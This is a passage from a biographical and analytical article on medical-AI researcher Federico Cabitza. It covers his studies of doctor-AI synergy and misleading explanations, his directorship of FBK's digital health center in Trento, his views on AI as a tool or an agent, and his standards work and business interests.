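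| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Gave up a right answer when advice was wrong | Kept a wrong answer when advice was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 9% | 84% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 14% | 59% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 10% | 19% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 15% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 15% | 66% |
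| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 22% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 36% | 23% |

In the knee MRI study, radiologists changed 21 right answers to wrong ones after wrong advice from the AI program, and 46 wrong answers to right ones after right advice. In another 238 decisions, they kept a wrong answer although the program had the right one. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer it gave.

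The paper's main theorem gives two conditions for synergy, assuming that doctors keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. Doctors with AI do better than doctors alone if right advice corrects more answers than wrong advice makes wrong. In the 100-case example, these numbers are 10 and 6. Doctors with AI do better than the AI alone if they keep a right answer despite wrong advice more often than they keep a wrong answer despite right advice, which in the example happens 6 times and 5 times. Doctors with AI therefore get 84 cases right, compared with 80 for doctors alone and 83 for the AI alone. Both conditions follow from subtracting one accuracy from another. They explain where a gain came from but cannot predict whether a new system will produce one.

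Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, and in all three the AI was less accurate than the doctors. In the other four it was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. But their counts suggest that the doctors in those four studies were less accurate than the AI because they rejected most of its good advice. They also kept at least 84% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so it had hardly discouraged them from correcting it.

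The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, so these figures may not hold for a real program, which may fail on the same difficult cases as the doctors and leave them fewer of its errors to catch. Some studies also have more decisions than participants multiplied by cases, so their decisions are not all independent. The ECG study, for example, has 840 decisions from 21 people and 20 recordings.

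Simpler measures can be more misleading. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and argued against measuring the AI's influence by how often clinicians agreed with it. Agreement reached 81% in their data, but a doctor who agrees with the AI may already have held the same view. In the 100-case example, the doctor's final answers match the AI's in 89 cases, although its advice changed only 16 of them.

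### When explanations mislead

In 2017 Cabitza named black boxes as one of the dangers of medical AI. The usual remedy is to provide explanations, but a plausible explanation may persuade a doctor to accept wrong advice, which Cabitza's group calls the "white-box paradox". In *Explanations considered harmful* (2024), Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which right advice comes with a bad explanation.

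The participants were 22 master's students in artificial intelligence, not doctors. Each solved 19 logic puzzles with help from a simulated version of ChatGPT. It answered 13 puzzles correctly, but gave misleading explanations for six of those. In one puzzle, students had to find the word that did not belong. The program correctly picked "flowers", but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers. To build trust, the researchers placed nine right answers in a row at the start.

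The students were significantly less accurate when a right answer came with a misleading explanation than when the explanation was sound. The effect was large. If one score were picked at random from each condition, the score with sound explanations would be higher about 79% of the time. Accuracy fell more among weaker students. The students were almost equally confident in both conditions, so they apparently did not notice anything wrong.

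The paper's account of why this happened is not fully convincing. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the explanations satisfied the students, who then did not check the advice. But the advice was right, so a student who followed it without checking would have answered correctly. The errors must have come from students who rejected or misread it, perhaps because the explanation made the answer look doubtful. The two conditions also used different puzzles, although the researchers report that those with misleading explanations were, if anything, easier. They describe the study as exploratory.

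*Don't Be Fooled* (2025) tested 160 people and found that incorrect explanations reduced the joint performance of people and AI, and left people reasoning about the task in flawed ways after the collaboration ended. This is a measured effect on what people can do without AI, but it is not deskilling in the strict sense, since nobody lost a professional skill built up over years.

Cabitza and colleagues recommend that a system explain its advice only when its confidence in that advice is above a high threshold. This would remove some persuasive explanations of wrong answers. It would not have helped the students with the flower puzzle, where the advice was right and only the explanation was wrong.

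## His present post and public positions on AI

On 7 November 2025, the board of Fondazione Bruno Kessler appointed Cabitza director of its Center for Digital Health and Wellbeing for three years. He took over on 1 February 2026 from Stefano Forti, who had led the center for five years. The center, which is much larger than Cabitza's laboratory in Milan, has about 75 researchers and technologists and develops software that the provincial health service offers its patients.

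### The center in Trento

The center is one of 12 at FBK. According to FBK's *call for applications for the Director of the Center for Digital Health* (2025), it works on prevention and on the management of chronic conditions such as cancer and Parkinson's disease. Its link to local care is TrentinoSalute 4.0, a partnership that FBK, the Autonomous Province of Trento and the province's health service set up in 2018. The center has four research units:

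- Data Science for Health, under Giuseppe Jurman, who wrote the 2026 editorial on medical models with Cabitza, predicts the course of chronic diseases and generates synthetic health data
- Intelligent Digital Agents, under Mauro Dragoni, builds digital assistants for prevention and mental health
- Digital Health Research, under Oscar Mayora, tests whether digital treatments work
- the Digital Health Innovation Lab, under Claudio Eccher, develops platforms for patients and clinicians

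Cabitza has kept his professorship in Milan, which the terms of his FBK post allow. FBK's *Director for the Research Center in Digital Health & Well-Being* lets the director hold outside engagements that create no conflict of interest, and it left working time and pay to be agreed between FBK and the person it chose. FBK can renew the appointment once, for another three years. The AI Week conference lists both posts on its speaker page, *Federico Cabitza*.

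In May 2026 he opened a "Center Day" at which researchers showed 28 posters and demonstrations, including a system for managing the flow of patients through emergency rooms. FBK's *Digital Health* (2026) reports two plans he announced there. The first was an internal competition, with a September deadline and a €10,000 budget, for up to three projects by teams of three to five people from different disciplines. Clinicians and academics from outside FBK could join the teams. The second was a new unit called DEEVA, for "Design, Evidence, Deployability Assessment", which would study whether a technology can fit into clinical work.

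It is too early to judge the center by his plans, because much of the center's work that FBK announced in 2026 began under Forti. A study of eye screening in infants, published in February, followed a trial that opened in March 2024. TreC Mamma, a pregnancy app that the center extended to partners and families in April, dates from 2023.

### AI as a "normal" technology

Cabitza set out his programme in the February 2026 interview with FBK Magazine. He begins with the gap between how long people live and how long they live in good health. He argues that the last "thousand weeks" of life, about 19 years, should not become a long period of dependence, both for people's own sake and because a universal health system could not afford it. In his view, AI can help only if staff use it every day, so he wants to move beyond demonstrations, special projects and isolated pilots and make AI a "normal"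 technology, part of routine care.

He sets three conditions for this. The first is a culture of evaluation. A hospital has to know whether a model is reliable and useful in its own wards, and whether it adds complexity, shifts responsibility or creates dependence on the technology. The second is accountable data governance, because medical AI often fails without anyone noticing when nobody can trace where the data came from or what they meant to the people who recorded them. The third is deliberate adoption. Cabitza dislikes the word "deployment", which European regulation uses for this phase, because it suggests an almost mechanical process. He compares adoption to welcoming a new member into a community, which takes attention and care after the first day. In practice this means training, rules for use, audits and a clear division of responsibilities.

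Without these conditions, he expects "apparent innovation", which attracts press coverage and then disappears. To avoid this, he proposes a fixed path in which researchers start from a clinical need, define the use precisely, design the system with the staff, test it at several sites, and only then extend it. The Province would provide common standards and secure data infrastructure as a public asset, and the health service would fit the tools into its work and document the results. He wants this to reach family doctors and community nurses, who often have fewer resources than hospital specialists.

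Few people in the field would object to the three conditions, but each one takes staff time, and the nurses and family doctors he most wants to reach have the least of it. A small practice cannot run its own validation study or audit, so the plan depends heavily on the Province and the health service doing that work for everyone. His first measures in Trento are also modest compared with his aim. The internal competition rewards demonstrations and research protocols, although he wanted to move beyond demonstrations. DEEVA fits his programme better, since its main job would be evaluation.

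### Alternatives instead of answers

Cabitza describes good medical AI as a device that "opens up reasoning" rather than one that gives answers. For a patient with chest pain, a conventional system might return "heart attack, 78%". The kind he has in mind would list the plausible causes, give the findings for and against each, identify the missing test that would best distinguish between them, and leave the doctor to weigh the risk of waiting. He prefers this because generative AI is persuasive and predictive AI has a reputation for objectivity that it does not always deserve, so a bare answer from either may end the discussion too early. He also wants technology to protect the relationship between doctor and patient and the quality of clinical reasoning, which he considers fragile.

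The proposal fits his group's findings on automation bias, but it may not prevent that bias. A doctor who already favours one diagnosis can pick out the arguments that support it. His group has tested explanations of this kind, which it calls "pro-hoc". They give arguments for each possible answer without recommending one. According to his curriculum vitae at FBK, the study provided evidence that AI explanations can reinforce existing biases. A list of alternatives also takes longer to read than a single answer, which matters in an emergency room.

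In the same interview, he hopes that AI will become "almost invisible", built into the tools that staff already use. His examples are systems that transcribe consultations, interview patients before a visit and summarise the result for the doctor, or check a record for gaps and contradictions. This hope is also in tension with the rest of his programme, because a device that opens up reasoning has to be visible to make the doctor stop and think.

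Paperwork and judgement are hard to separate in medicine, which makes it difficult to use invisible AI for one and visible AI for the other. If a summary leaves out the patient's remark that the pain started after a fall, the doctor may never consider a broken rib, however well a second system sets out the alternatives. Cabitza's early research on patient records showed how much meaning staff put into small details of what they wrote or left blank. He asks that staff validate records that AI has compiled, but checking a summary properly means going back to the conversation, which uses up some of the time saved.

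### Will AI change the paradigm of care?

The interviewer asked whether generative AI would remain a decision-support tool or radically change the paradigm of care. Cabitza replied that neither generative nor predictive AI would radically change it. He said both would instead change the "connective tissue" of the work, meaning how professionals document, coordinate, and talk to each other and to patients.

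Eight months later, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that is hard to reconcile with this answer. Its AI system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI (October 2026) reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%, so the system's lead did not depend on rare diseases alone.

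A simulated patient does not forget a symptom, refuse a test or get worse while waiting for the result, and nobody has to notice that the patient looks ill. Every case from a medical journal has an established diagnosis, while many people who see a doctor turn out to have nothing serious or never get a clear explanation. In practice, generalists can also refer hard cases to specialists. These differences make the size of the real gap uncertain, but they do not make it likely that a difference of 47 percentage points, or of 33 on ordinary emergencies, would disappear on a real ward.

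The study also compared the system with doctors, and not with doctors who had its advice. Cabitza's own data suggest why that matters. In the six experiments that his group pooled for *Calibrating Reliance*, doctors kept their own answer 72% of the time when the program contradicted them. Suppose that physicians who are right in 36% of cases received advice that is right in 83%, and treated it the same way whether it was right or wrong. They would then be right in

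0.72 × 36% + 0.28 × 83% ≈ 49%

of cases. This would help them a little and waste most of what the system knows. The calculation is only an illustration, since doctors facing a baffling case may defer more readily than they did in those experiments. But it shows what is at stake in keeping AI as an adviser. When the program and the doctor are about equally good, a doctor who has the last word can catch some of its errors. When the program is right more than twice as often, the same arrangement may cost patients a correct diagnosis.

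As a forecast about diagnosis, Cabitza's claim looks doubtful. If a system chooses the questions, orders the tests and names the disease better than a physician, it does more than improve coordination. Even in his own example, AI that interviews patients before a visit takes over part of what doctors have always done. His claim holds up better for the patients his center mainly serves. Someone with Parkinson's disease, diabetes and a weak heart usually has the diagnoses already, but three specialists and a family doctor prescribe without talking to each other. A more accurate diagnostic program would do little about that.

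### Tool or agent?

Cabitza had already taken a position on this larger question in *The need to move away from agential-AI* (2022), published with Campagner and Simone in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. "Agential" AI is AI conceived as an agent that forms a judgement or acts on its own account, like a colleague giving a second opinion. The alternative is to conceive of AI as an instrument that a group of people use to reach their own judgement.

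The position continues a line that Cabitza and Simone had followed for years. In their work on "affording mechanisms", they had already denied that software contains knowledge. If they are right, a diagnostic program has no opinion to offer, only a result that somebody has to interpret, and calling it a colleague invites people to give it an authority it lacks. In the 2026 interview Cabitza also warned against AI that creates dependency, reduces vigilance or shifts responsibility "in opaque ways". A doctor who "disagreed with the AI" seems to need a justification, whereas a doctor who found a reading implausible and checked it has simply done the job. The choice of metaphor also affects what engineers build, because those trying to make an agent work to raise its accuracy when it works alone, while those trying to make an instrument test what a team achieves with it.

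The case for the opposite view has grown stronger since 2022. MAI-DxO decides which question to ask next and which test to order, and "agent" is the ordinary word for such a system. The word can also make people more careful. A hospital that admits a program is acting will limit what it may do, log its actions and name a person who answers for them. If the hospital calls the program a tool, it may assume that the user has everything under control. And if the program alone is much more accurate than the doctor, designing it as an instrument protects the doctor's role but harms the patient.

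One can call a program an agent without believing that it understands anything. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), Luciano Floridi argued that AI is a new form of agency that can solve problems without being intelligent. On this view, the important question is who controls the agent and is responsible for it, which is close to Cabitza's own concern. Floridi and Cabitza published *Artificial Intelligence: The Use of New Machines* with the Milan publisher Bompiani in 2021.

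Cabitza's practice is less strict than the title of the 2022 article. His simulation of knee MRI readings gave the program a vote alongside two radiologists, much like a third colleague. He now directs a center with a unit for Intelligent Digital Agents, and he has compared adopting AI to welcoming a new member, which is close to the language he objected to. The article's view is most defensible as a rule that a named person must always answer for a decision, but it is out of date as a description of what the newest systems do.

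He has discussed AI with general audiences. His 2021 talk at Milan Digital Week was titled "Not Oracles, But Spirit Levels", after the tool that shows builders whether a surface is level as they work. In October 2024 he spoke at TEDx Milan on "AI: A Tool to Use or a Partner to Collaborate With?" In an article for *Agenda Digitale*, an Italian online magazine, he argued that AI is a new element in the workplace that directly affects workers, not just software to install.

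### Standards, medical ethics and business interests

Cabitza also works on the rules for medical software. From January 2022 to October 2024 he represented his department at CEI, the Italian electrotechnical committee, in its group on medical equipment and software. Since November 2024 he has taken part, through CEI, in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the main international committee for AI standards. Such committees turn general requirements, such as robustness, into procedures that manufacturers can follow and auditors can check. He was in the study group that FNOMCeO, the national federation of Italian medical associations, set up to revise Article 78 of the code of medical ethics, which covers the use of information technology in clinical practice. Since July 2024 he has sat on the committee that coordinates his university's agreement on AI with AGID, the Italian government's digital agency.

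Cabitza helped found RedOpen, a university spin-off company, in 2019 and is its scientific director. The company assesses how digital systems, especially AI, affect data protection and fundamental rights under the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and the EU AI Act. According to his curriculum vitae, it had four employees at the end of 2024 and a turnover of €252,548 in 2023.

His University of Milano-Bicocca page also describes him as a consultant to Deloitte Italia's healthcare business and to Siemens Healthineers Italia, the Italian branch of a medical scanner maker. Part of that page is old, so these relationships may have ended. His CV lists one Deloitte contract, from 2019, on electronic registers for clinical research and medical decisions. He lists the medical device maker Medtronic and the diagnostics company Diasorin among his long-term partners.

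None of this is unusual for an Italian professor of computer science, and he discloses it himself. But RedOpen earns money from the kind of assessment he recommends in public, which the AI Act makes more necessary, so he gains if hospitals and companies take his advice. His 2017 JAMA article warned about over-reliance and black boxes two years before the firm existed, which suggests that his views predate his financial interest. At the Center Day he said that commercial interests feed much of the noise around AI in health, and that FBK should guide citizens, professionals and policymakers towards the safest and most effective tools. His consulting raises a more practical issue for that work in Trento, because someone else will have to sign the report if DEEVA evaluates a product from a company that has paid DEEVA's director.
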